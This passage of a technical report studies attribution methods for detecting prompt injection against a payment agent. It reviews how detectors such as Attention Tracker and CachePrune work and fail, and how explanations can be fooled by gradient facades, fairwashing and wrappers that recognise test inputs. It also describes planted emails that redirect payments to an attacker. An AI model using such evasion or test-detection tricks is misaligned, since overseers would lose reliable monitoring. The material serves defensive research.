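The manipulation also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps for 50 predictions from each model and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. Their trust in the manipulated heatmaps averaged 2.67 out of 4, not far below the 3.00 for the originals.

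This attack requires control over training, which someone who can only email the payment agent does not have. The result also matters for honestly trained models, because information can still reach an action through neighbouring tokens or large vectors. A near-zero weight on a planted message is therefore weak evidence that the message had no effect.

### Attention in large language models

Large language models often put a lot of attention on tokens that mean very little, a pattern known as an attention sink. This complication played no part in the 2019 exchange. The sink is usually the first token of the input, which may be just a marker for the start of the text. It can take 20% to 50% of all the attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The effect's size varies by head. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of the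 last layer and a weak one in the first head of the first layer.

The usual explanation for the sink is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the model learns to put the excess weight where it does no harm. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. It can't attend to any other token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax is the cause and traces the sink to one layer in which the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large and nearly identical for all inputs.

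Builders may lose information if they discard the sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that the sink holds structured, global information that affects what the model writes. In models that handle images, sinks also appear on patches that show little of interest. A gate that relied on the highest weight could therefore identify a blank patch of background as the cause.

Newer designs reduce some of these effects but leave others in place. In experiments from *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the model that put less attention on its first token also relied more heavily on the end of its input. An agent's latest tool result is usually near the end of its record, so a gate on such a model could detect high attention on untrusted content simply because of the content's position.

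One response is to measure how informative each head is instead of assuming that all heads are equally informative. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. The paper reports attributions about as good as those from methods that need much more computation.

The way attention heads are combined can change which text looks more important. In an invented example, one head puts a weight of 0.02 on the planted message and 0.01 on the user's request, while a second head puts 0.10 on the message and 0.40 on the request. A plain average gives the message 0.06 and the request 0.205, so the request looks more important. Now suppose removal tests had supported multiplying the first head's weights by 100 and the second's by only 0.5. Adding the results gives the message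 2.05 and the request 1.2, so the message looks more important.

AT2 gives the old argument a better empirical basis, because anyone can check its predictions by removing the text. But it learns from a sample of cases, and its accuracy on those doesn't establish its accuracy on others. The image method with 1,152 weights learns in a similar way, and its developers trained it only on examples where the model's final answer was correct. That choice makes sense for explaining good reasoning, but a security gate would need training examples in which an injection had succeeded. Even those would not cover text that an attacker had designed to mislead the estimator.

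### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker*, the best-known injection detector built on attention, measures something simpler than AT2 does. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction. In some heads, that total dropped sharply when the data contained an injection. They called this the distraction effect, and it was larger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

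The first step is to find the heads that show the effect. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple command to ignore the instruction. For each head they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its attention on the instruction in both sets. They kept a head if

$$(\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\sigma_{\text{normal}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0,$$

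with $k = 4$. The two groups have to be far apart for a head to qualify, and only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 did, or about three of its 1,024. Being selective helped a lot. On a set of prompts collected by the company deepset, those few heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. With $k = 5$, only about one head remained and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

The second step is to calculate a focus score for the new input. The original paper defines it as the average attention that the chosen heads put on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee found that the published code uses a ratio instead:

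$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)},$$

where $A(I)$ is the attention on the instruction and $A(D)$ the attention on the data. The code calculates the ratio for each chosen head and averages the results. The last step compares the average with a threshold, and the detector rejects the input if the score is too low.

An attention sink outside both spans does not affect the ratio. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the user's request, 0.10 on a tool result and the remaining 0.60 on the first token and other formatting. The focus score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. If a stronger sink halved the attention on both spans, the score would still be 0.75, but the average in the paper would fall from 0.30 to 0.15.

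But the ratio also drops when the agent has more to read. Suppose the tool returns a long, harmless list of past payments, and the head puts 0.50 on it while keeping 0.30 on the request. The score is then 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm with no attack present. A short injected email that drew 0.25 and left 0.15 on the request would give the same score, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

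Hung and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving Llama 3 the same instruction with more and more data, and the score declined only slightly. In their main tests, on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, their method's AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset prompts and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark. Prompt-Guard, a trained detector from Meta, scored 0.75 and 0.97 on the same two. However, the inputs in these tests were single pieces of text, much shorter and plainer than an agent's tool results.

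### What happened on agent tasks

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee published a test of Attention Tracker on the same five models with AgentDojo and two other sets of attacks on agents. For AgentDojo, they used the step where the agent reads the tool result containing the injection, and treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. They also corrected a bug in the original code that could shift the boundary between instruction and data by a token. That shift could change the score completely if it moved an attention sink into the instruction span.

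With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, as in the original method, the average AUROC was 0.97 on the deepset prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Gemma 2 did fairly well at 0.83, but Qwen2 scored 0.39, so attacked inputs looked safer than harmless ones more often than not.

Choosing the heads on AgentDojo itself raised the average only to 0.62. Part of the reason is Attention Tracker's selection rule, which keeps a head only if its focus on the instruction falls during an attack. In Qwen2, 41.7% of the heads focused more on the instruction during attacks on AgentDojo, so the rule discards them. Such heads provided almost no useful signal on the single-turn prompts.

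Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, keeps every head and lets it count in either direction. It uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method, to give each head a weight of roughly

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where the means and variances are those of the head's focus score. If a head averages 0.60 under attack and 0.40 otherwise, with a variance of 0.01 in each case, its weight is 0.20/0.02, or 10. A head that moves the same distance in the other direction gets −10. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high.

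The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. "Synthetic" means the method learned from the made-up sentences, and "same source" means it learned from other examples in the same dataset.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo (bank and Slack) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
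| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA's 0.94 on AgentDojo shows that attention contains a usable signal in agent tasks, but the detector had to be trained on AgentDojo to find it. When AttnDA was trained on any of the other datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. The weights it learned on AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned elsewhere. Hidden-state classifiers, which use the model's internal vectors instead of its attention, transferred even worse in the same study, so poor transfer isn't unique to attention.

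The sample was also very small. GPU memory limited Kawasaki and Lee to AgentDojo's bank and Slack tasks, which gave them 51 examples for training and testing combined. Their 95% interval for the 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and it leaves out the uncertainty from training on so few cases. A quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent direction when the researchers resampled the training data. The sample is also too small to show how a gate would behave at a strict threshold. Even if all 51 examples were harmless test cases, one false alarm would be a rate of 2%, and a busy payment system may need a much lower one. The gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is probably real, but 0.94 is a poor estimate of how well the detector would perform in real use.

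### From an alarm to a repair

If a detector only raises alarms, the gate must either stop or continue. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that stopping amounts to a denial of service, since the user's task goes undone. Their system, Rennervate, tries to find the injected words and delete them.

Rennervate collects the attention that each token of outside text receives from the tokens of the model's response. A small trained network combines these numbers across heads and response tokens, giving more weight to the ones that have been useful for spotting injections. It then estimates whether each outside token belongs to an injected instruction. The system averages neighbouring estimates to smooth out stray errors, removes the tokens still classified as injected, and reports an attack if enough of them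 occur in a row.

To train it, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injections covering five kinds of attack and 300 language tasks, such as summarising and translating. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences and remained effective against attackers who knew about it. These results are encouraging for attention as an input to a trained detector. But AttnDA had trouble with transfer, so a builder should check that this defence performs as well on their own agent's tool results before relying on it to edit payment records, since deleting the wrong few tokens from an invoice could remove Alice's account number.

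### Where attention fits in a gate

Attention is most useful to the payment agent for choosing which texts to test. Suppose the record contains 40 separate texts. Testing each by removal would take 40 extra runs, but a gate could use attention to choose five and test only those. AgentWatcher similarly passes the most attended text to a judge. The shortlist should be evaluated by how often it contains the planted text in attacks that succeeded. If the text that caused the action ranks sixth, the gate never tests it and wrongly clears the action.

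A low focus score can also be a reason for the agent to pause and ask the user before sending money, if the builder controls the model and has trained the detector on harmless and attacked runs of the same agent. The harmless runs should include the longest bank statements and email threads the agent is likely to read, because Attention Tracker's ratio is most likely to go wrong on those. The useful attention heads are specific to one model, so the builder would have to choose them again after every model update, and test again after any change to the prompt's layout.

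A high focus score is not a good reason to approve a transfer. In a data-flow attack that changes only the recipient, the agent may attend to the user's request as much as usual. Attention Tracker measures attention before the agent writes the transfer, so its score isn't tied to the recipient. Measuring attention from the recipient's account number, once the agent has written it, would suit the gate better. But Alice's real number also comes from a tool result, so heavy attention to that result would not distinguish her payment from Mallory's.

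## Using gradients as the signal

Attention weights describe one step of a model's calculation, whereas a gradient covers every step from input to output. Once the payment agent has written a recipient's account number, software can calculate how quickly the probability of that number would change if each token in the record changed slightly. This takes one backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, and scores all 40 texts in the record at once, without 40 extra runs. The builder needs the model's weights, which rules out most rented models.

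Between 2017 and 2020, several groups changed models' gradients almost arbitrarily while barely affecting the predictions. Researchers had long treated gradients as a more trustworthy signal than attention, and Jain and Wallace used them to judge attention. The groups worked on image classifiers and small language models, so their success rates don't carry over to current agents, but the mathematical reasons for their success are more general.

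### Four ways to use a gradient

In the table, $f$ is the model's score for the output in question, $x_i$ is one part of the input and $x'$ is the reference input.

| Method | Score | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$ | Finding the inputs to which the output is most sensitive |
| Gradient times input | $x_i \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$ | Estimating how much each input's actual value contributed |
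| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$ | Dividing the change from the reference among the inputs |
| Grad-CAM | $\max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$ | Finding the rough area of an image that supported a class |

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each $A^k$ is a grid showing where that layer detected one kind of pattern, and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class's score with respect to $A^k$, averaged over the grid. Language models have no such layer, but Grad-CAM matters here because attackers have tested it heavily.

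For text, each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. A common way to score a whole token, called gradient times input, is to multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products.

Gradient times input is exact when the model is linear. If $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is (1, 4), the gradients are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the correct contributions, 3 and 8. In other models, the method treats the slope as constant between the input and zero. Like the plain gradient, it therefore understates the input's contribution on the flat part of the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$.

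### Why a gradient can change when the output doesn't

Take the function

$$f(x) = x + \frac{2}{1000}\sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.002\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.002, so its graph looks like a straight line. Its slope, however, is $1 + 2\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −1 and 3. The slope is 3 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 0.00314$, although the output rises by only 0.00314 between those points. Someone looking only at the gradient would conclude that increasing the input strongly raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1, which gives 1.002.

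With two inputs, an attacker can change which one ranks first while keeping the output exactly the same. Suppose $f = x_1 + \frac{2}{1000}\sin(1000x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradients are 1 and 2, so the second input looks twice as important as the first. Raising $x_2$ by 0.00157 cuts its gradient to zero, which makes the second input look irrelevant. This also raises the output by 0.002, but the attacker can cancel that rise by lowering $x_1$ by 0.002.

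Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain this in terms of curvature. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way. They prove that, for two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

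$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0),$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between the points, which gives the gradient more room to change.

The number $\beta$ comes from the network's activation functions. Many image classifiers use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner. The theorem applies to a rounded version called softplus, and a larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. Lowering $\beta$ therefore lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, but the theorem doesn't cover their attention layers,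 which add more curvature.

### Attacks through the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tried to change the heatmaps of 512 ImageNet photographs without changing their predicted labels. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and could alter each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some attacks lowered the scores of the most important pixels, some moved the heatmap's centre, and others shifted the scores towards a chosen region. In one example, the heatmap for a truck moved to a cloud above it.

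Even random noise of that size pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods tested. Deliberate attacks were much more effective, and integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. The noise result matters for a gate even when nobody is attacking it. A builder should measure how much the scores move when someone harmlessly rewords an email, because a threshold finer than that movement would be meaningless.

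Dombrowski and colleagues then tried to make an image's whole heatmap match a chosen target. With full access to the classifier, they made hard-to-see changes to a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap resembled that of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The classifier's answer never changed, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. In one image, the heatmap spelled out that the explanation had been manipulated.

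Ghorbani and colleagues place the fault in the network rather than in the methods. A gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack, and that sensitivity really does change abruptly. This is a fair defence of gradients as measurements, but a gate needs a score that depends on what caused the payment, and local sensitivity may have little to do with that.

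Like the earlier image attacks, these would be harder to carry out for someone who can only email the agent. They also left the prediction unchanged, so they correspond to framing an innocent supplier. To get money sent to Mallory, an attacker would have to meet the harder joint objective.

### Smoothing, retraining and averaging

If curvature is the problem, one answer is to smooth it out. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues instead calculate the heatmap on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, with $\beta$ set to about 1. They prove that the two methods are nearly the same for a single-layer network. The softplus method needs one pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both methods recovered something close to the original heatmap from manipulated images. Attacks that targeted the smoothed heatmaps directly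 still had some effect, but much less than attacks on the plain methods.

The drawback of smoothing is that the smoothed network is not the one that made the decision. Rieger and Hansen (2020) object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation. This objection is serious for a gate, because if the smoothed copy would have paid Alice and the real agent paid Mallory, the copy's gradients explain a payment that never happened. Builders who use smoothing should at least check that both networks propose the same action.

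Another answer is to reduce the model's curvature during training. Penalising changes in the gradient around each training example does this directly, but it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues found a method that needs less. They move each training image a short distance at right angles to its gradient and train the model to keep its prediction the same there. If the output stays constant in those directions, the gradient has to keep pointing the same way.

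They compared this training with softplus smoothing on small greyscale pictures of clothes. Under their strongest attack on the important pixels, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after was 0.69 with their training and 0.54 with smoothing alone. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% as the training covered larger changes. Each picture has only 784 pixels, so the result is little evidence of whether the same training would be practical for a large language model. The training also doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the heatmap can change for any particular input, which certified stability would require.

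Rieger and Hansen leave the model alone and average several attribution methods. If $\hat{E}$ is the true explanation, $E_j$ the answer from method $j$ and $\bar{E}$ the average of $J$ methods, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2.$$

The average therefore has a smaller error than a typical method as long as the methods' results differ, though it can still be worse than the best method. If an attack pushes every method in the same direction, their results stop differing and averaging barely reduces the error.

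They tested it against an attacker who knew the model's weights, the methods and their proportions in the mix. Over 100 images, the attack raised the average heatmap's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. In another test, the attacker tried to remove the scores from the middle of the heatmap. The average kept 14% of its original score there, while single methods kept 1% to 6%. Averaging helped, but a gate that loses 86% of its signal would probably still clear the transfer.

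### Attacks through the model

Rieger and Hansen assume that the attacker cannot change the model. The problem is considerably worse if the attacker can. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took three pretrained ImageNet classifiers and trained them a little further, with a penalty for producing faithful heatmaps. Some of the altered models always highlighted the edge of the picture. Others swapped the heatmaps for elephants with those for fire engines. The models' accuracy dropped by only about 2 percentage points.

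The altered models gave false heatmaps across the whole validation set, so the attacker did not need to change the images. A model altered to fool layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, also fooled Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, so averaging those methods would help little. On census data, the same technique removed race and sex from the explanation of an income prediction and left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

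*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows why this is possible with the example of a bank that discriminates against women. The bank's loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so anyone who looks at the gradient can see the problem. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third input. Tax is always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is always zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the model without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times this expression changes the weights to 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Every applicant gets the same answer as before, but gender now looks trivial in the gradient.

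The general theorem uses the same trick. Real data vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs, as the three loan inputs vary in only two, and training fixes the model's slope only along those directions. If the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions and the model has $D$ inputs, then for any chosen target there is another model with identical outputs on the data whose gradient matches the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. (The proof first scales each entry to between −0.5 and 0.5.) No test on ordinary data could tell the two models apart. If photographs with 150,000 inputs varied in 1,000 directions, the error would be at most 0.007.

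Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies in directions in which the data vary. In the bank's case, this gives the honest and manipulated models the same scores, about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. The calculation is easy because the tax rule is known exactly. For an agent, someone would have to estimate the directions in which ordinary emails vary. The attacker can also write an unusual email, and two models that agree on ordinary ones may behave quite differently on it.

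In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied a model attack to language models. They trained a small "façade" network whose output was nearly uniform across answers but whose gradients were very large on chosen words, then merged it with BERT. The façade dominated the merged model's gradients but had little effect on its predictions, which matched the original model's 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% of the time on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The merged model also ran in the standard code for a larger version of BERT, so its size would not reveal the manipulation.

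One façade drew attention to the first word of the text. The table shows how often that word received the highest score. For the results in the last column, the attacker had also trained the original model to have small gradients.

| Task and method | Original | With façade | Façade and small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, input gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Sentiment, SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
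| Sentiment, integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Sentence pairs, input gradient | 0.6% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Sentence pairs, SmoothGrad | 1.1% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Sentence pairs, integrated gradients | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

SmoothGrad gave almost no protection, because averaging over nearby inputs does not help when the gradients are misleading at all of them. Integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation for the same reason they worked on the sine function. The façade's output hardly changes between the reference and the input, so its large slopes mostly cancel out. But an attacker who also prepares the original model can weaken that resistance, as the last column shows.

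The façade built for the sentiment task also hid a gender bias in the model that tells surgeons from physicians, so an attacker would not need to build a new façade for each model. Under the plain gradient, pronouns such as "he" and "her" went from scoring 15% above the average word to 56% below it. Integrated gradients still exposed the bias.

A gate is exposed to this attack if it uses weights from an untrusted supplier. The user's request usually comes before any tool result, so a façade that moved credit towards the start of the record could make it look as if the user had requested Mallory's payment. Checking that a downloaded file matches the supplier's published copy would detect tampering in transit, but not by the supplier. Fine-tuning might remove the façade, but Wang and colleagues point out that it would also change the model, so nobody could tell whether a new explanation reflected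 the old behaviour. They recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. A removal test complements a gradient well because it uses only the model's outputs, which misleading gradients don't affect.

### Faithfulness without an attacker

Gradient methods can also fail when no one is manipulating them. Adebayo and colleagues, whose sanity checks exposed Guided Backpropagation by scrambling a model's weights, also trained a model on random labels. If an attribution method gives much the same heatmap for that model as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining what the model learned. Grad-CAM passed these checks, but Heo and colleagues still fooled it. The checks can show that a heatmap ignores the model, but they can't prove that a heatmap which responds to the model explains it correctly.

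A harder test, called remove-and-retrain, deletes the inputs that a method ranks as important and trains a new model on what is left. If the ranking was good, accuracy should drop sharply. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) cites the finding that most gradient-based methods did no better on this test than a random ranking. This is limited evidence against those methods, because the new model can learn to use clues that the old one ignored. The test therefore measures which inputs contain information more than which ones the original model used.

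Bhalla and colleagues trace part of the problem to the models, whose outputs may change sharply when an irrelevant part of the image is removed. They make the model robust to such removals by alternating between finding the smallest sufficient part of each image and retraining the model to rely on it. They prove that the attributions then identify exactly the informative part, provided that the model is the best possible predictor and the image contains no redundant information. An agent's record often violates the second condition, for example when two emails both give Alice's account number. The agent would also have to run on the retrained model, or the attributions would again describe a different model from the one in use.

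Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) as a reason why attribution methods are bound to disagree. The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference. Linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution may do no better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

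For the sine function, integrated gradients with a reference of 0 give a score within 0.002 of $x$, whether the slope at $x$ is −1 or 3. The score therefore does not show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and it doesn't rule out a complete method working well on a particular model even if it fails on others in the class. For a gate, the most useful point is Bilodeau and colleagues' observation that running the model repeatedly can directly answer a precise question. For example, a removal test can answer "Would the agent still pay this account if the email were missing?", which is more precise than "Is this email important?"

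### CachePrune

Gradient attribution is also used to defend against prompt injection. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2025) uses it to help decide which parts of a language model's key-value cache to switch off. As the model reads, this cache stores a key and a value vector for each token at each layer so that later tokens can use them. CachePrune treats each entry in these vectors as a neuron and looks for the few that make the model obey outside text instead of treating it as information.

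The score is gradient times input, applied inside the model:

$$a = h \times \frac{\partial}{\partial h}\left[P(\text{poisoned response}) - P(\text{clean response})\right],$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value. A poisoned response follows the injected instruction, and a clean one follows the user's. CachePrune uses only the first token of each response, because that token often settles which instruction the model will follow. It calculates the scores on just eight example prompts and takes each neuron's highest score across the tokens. To protect normal answers, it considers only neurons that contribute much more to the poisoned response than to the clean one. It then sets up to 0.5% of all neurons to zero wherever the model reads outside text. The choice is fixed in advance, so the defence needs no extra model calls.

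On questions from the SQuAD dataset, this cut the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 27.9% to 7.4%, and the quality of the model's answers stayed about the same. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the rate fell from 69.0% to 15.2%. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.7% on SQuAD and from 25.6% to 5.5% on HotpotQA. Neurons chosen using one kind of attack still helped against another, but less. Against text-based injections on SQuAD, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 9.2% when the eight examples were also text-based, and to 16.9% when they involved code.

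These figures are encouraging for a defence that needs so few resources, and they don't depend on every score being faithful, since the researchers measured what happened after they switched the neurons off. But the tasks were answering questions and summarising conversations, with no tool calls. In a system that makes payments, a 5.5% attack success rate would still mean many stolen payments.

Attacks on heatmaps through the input matter less here than they would for a gate, because CachePrune doesn't calculate a score while the agent runs that an email could lower. Someone who could tamper with the eight examples might still influence which neurons are chosen. A supplier who tampered with the model might do the same by giving harmless neurons large gradients, so that they are pruned instead. The façade network manipulated gradients at the input, and it is an open question whether the same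 method would work on stored keys and values. The builder would have a good chance of noticing the problem, because pruning the wrong neurons would leave the attack success rate high in testing.

The more worrying attacker knows which neurons are turned off and searches for wording that gets the agent to obey without them. The CachePrune paper reports no such adaptive attack, nor any test with manipulated examples or weights. It also notes that the first token is not enough to tell whether the model obeys an injected instruction when the model answers that instruction at the end of its response. An agent may read a planted message early and act on it several steps later, so choosing neurons based on the first token may miss the relevant ones. CachePrune is designed to let the model keep using outside text as information, so it would probably do little about a false account number that an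 email states as fact.

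## Removing parts of the input to find the cause

Deleting an email from the payment agent's record and rerunning the model shows directly whether the agent still proposes the transfer. But the test can give the wrong answer, most easily when an attacker plants the same instruction twice.

### Why researchers call removal tests causal

Researchers call a removal test causal because, like an experiment, it alters the input and measures the change in the output. If removing the planted message lowers the probability of the transfer to Mallory from 0.80 to 0.008, the message affected that model's output on that input.

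Kim and colleagues call their measure causal only in an operational sense: it records the effect of removing one piece of text. It does not fully model how the texts, the agent's earlier steps and the action depend on one another. The result also depends on what replaces the removed text, since a blank, a placeholder and a harmless email may each give a different probability.

A removal test can also miss the source of an instruction if the agent's earlier reasoning repeats it and stays in the record. In one of Kim and colleagues' case studies, an agent read a landlord's notice containing a planted payment instruction and wrote in its reasoning that it had to make the payment. Software then cleaned the notice, but the agent made the payment anyway because its reasoning still repeated the instruction. A removal test at that point could give the notice a low score, although the notice had started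 the sequence.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME and ContextCite

The leave-one-out score is the drop in an action's log-probability when one text is removed. Computing it takes one extra evaluation of the model for each text. Each evaluation takes fairly little compute because the software only scores an action that already exists. The software can also run all the evaluations in one batch.

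Leave-one-out doesn't divide the credit among the texts. Suppose a transfer needs both an invoice and an approval email, and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.02 if either is missing. Each text scores 3.81. If the probability is still 0.02 with both removed, the pair also scores 3.81, so the individual scores add up to twice the joint effect.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide the credit. Imagine adding the texts to an empty record one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each raises the chance of the action when it arrives. A text's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

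$$\phi(X) = \sum_{R \subseteq T \setminus \{X\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(R \cup \{X\}) - v(R)\right],$$

where $X$ is the text in question, $T$ is the set of all $n$ texts and $v(R)$ is the probability of the action, or its log, when the record holds only the texts in $R$. Forty texts have about a trillion subsets, so in practice software samples a limited number of random orders.

LIME, published in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and penalises complicated explanations. SHAP, published a year later, has a version that fits a similar linear model but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

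*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to language models. It removes random sets of sentences from the context, measures the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model that sets most sentences' weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

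Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish sources that lead a model to write something from sources that merely support it. An invoice that states Alice's correct account number may support her payment, even though the agent took the number from the banking tool. A gate needs information about which source the agent used, and a removal test is designed to provide it.

### A model that recognised the test

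LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, and in 2019 researchers showed that a dishonest model could take advantage of this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a biased classifier but has to let a regulator examine it. The company wraps the classifier in a second program:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

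where $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ an innocent one. Real applicants get the biased decision. LIME and SHAP mostly see the innocent classifier, because most of their test inputs are artificial.

Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish real records from altered copies. They then built models that decided purely on race or sex, using data on criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. Against LIME, the wrapper moved the top score from race to an irrelevant feature in every test case on the first two datasets, and from sex to another feature in 91% of cases on the loan data. Against SHAP, it moved the top score away from the sensitive feature in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless classifier it used for altered inputs relied on a single feature.

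The wrapper built to fool LIME always gave the same answer as the biased classifier on real cases, but the one built to fool SHAP agreed with it only 75% to 91% of the time. The attack depended on recognising artificial inputs. LIME was very vulnerable once the recogniser's F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but they hid the bias completely only when the recogniser was very accurate. *SHLIME* (2025), a later study of the attack, also explains that it works because altered inputs often fall outside the range of real data.

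An attacker who can only email the payment agent can't put a wrapper around its model. But unnatural inputs can also mislead a test of a model that nobody has tampered with. Deleting the user's request leaves a series of tool calls that nobody asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given only the tool results might treat them as examples to imitate and make arbitrary new calls. A change in the agent's action may therefore come mostly from the strangeness of the record rather than from the missing text. Builders can estimate this effect by deleting irrelevant text from ordinary runs and measuring how much the scores change.

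### When two texts do the same job

Suppose an attacker plants the instruction to pay Mallory in each of two emails, and either email alone is enough to cause the transfer. The table uses invented probabilities.

| What the software removes | Probability of the transfer | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| One planted email (either one) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
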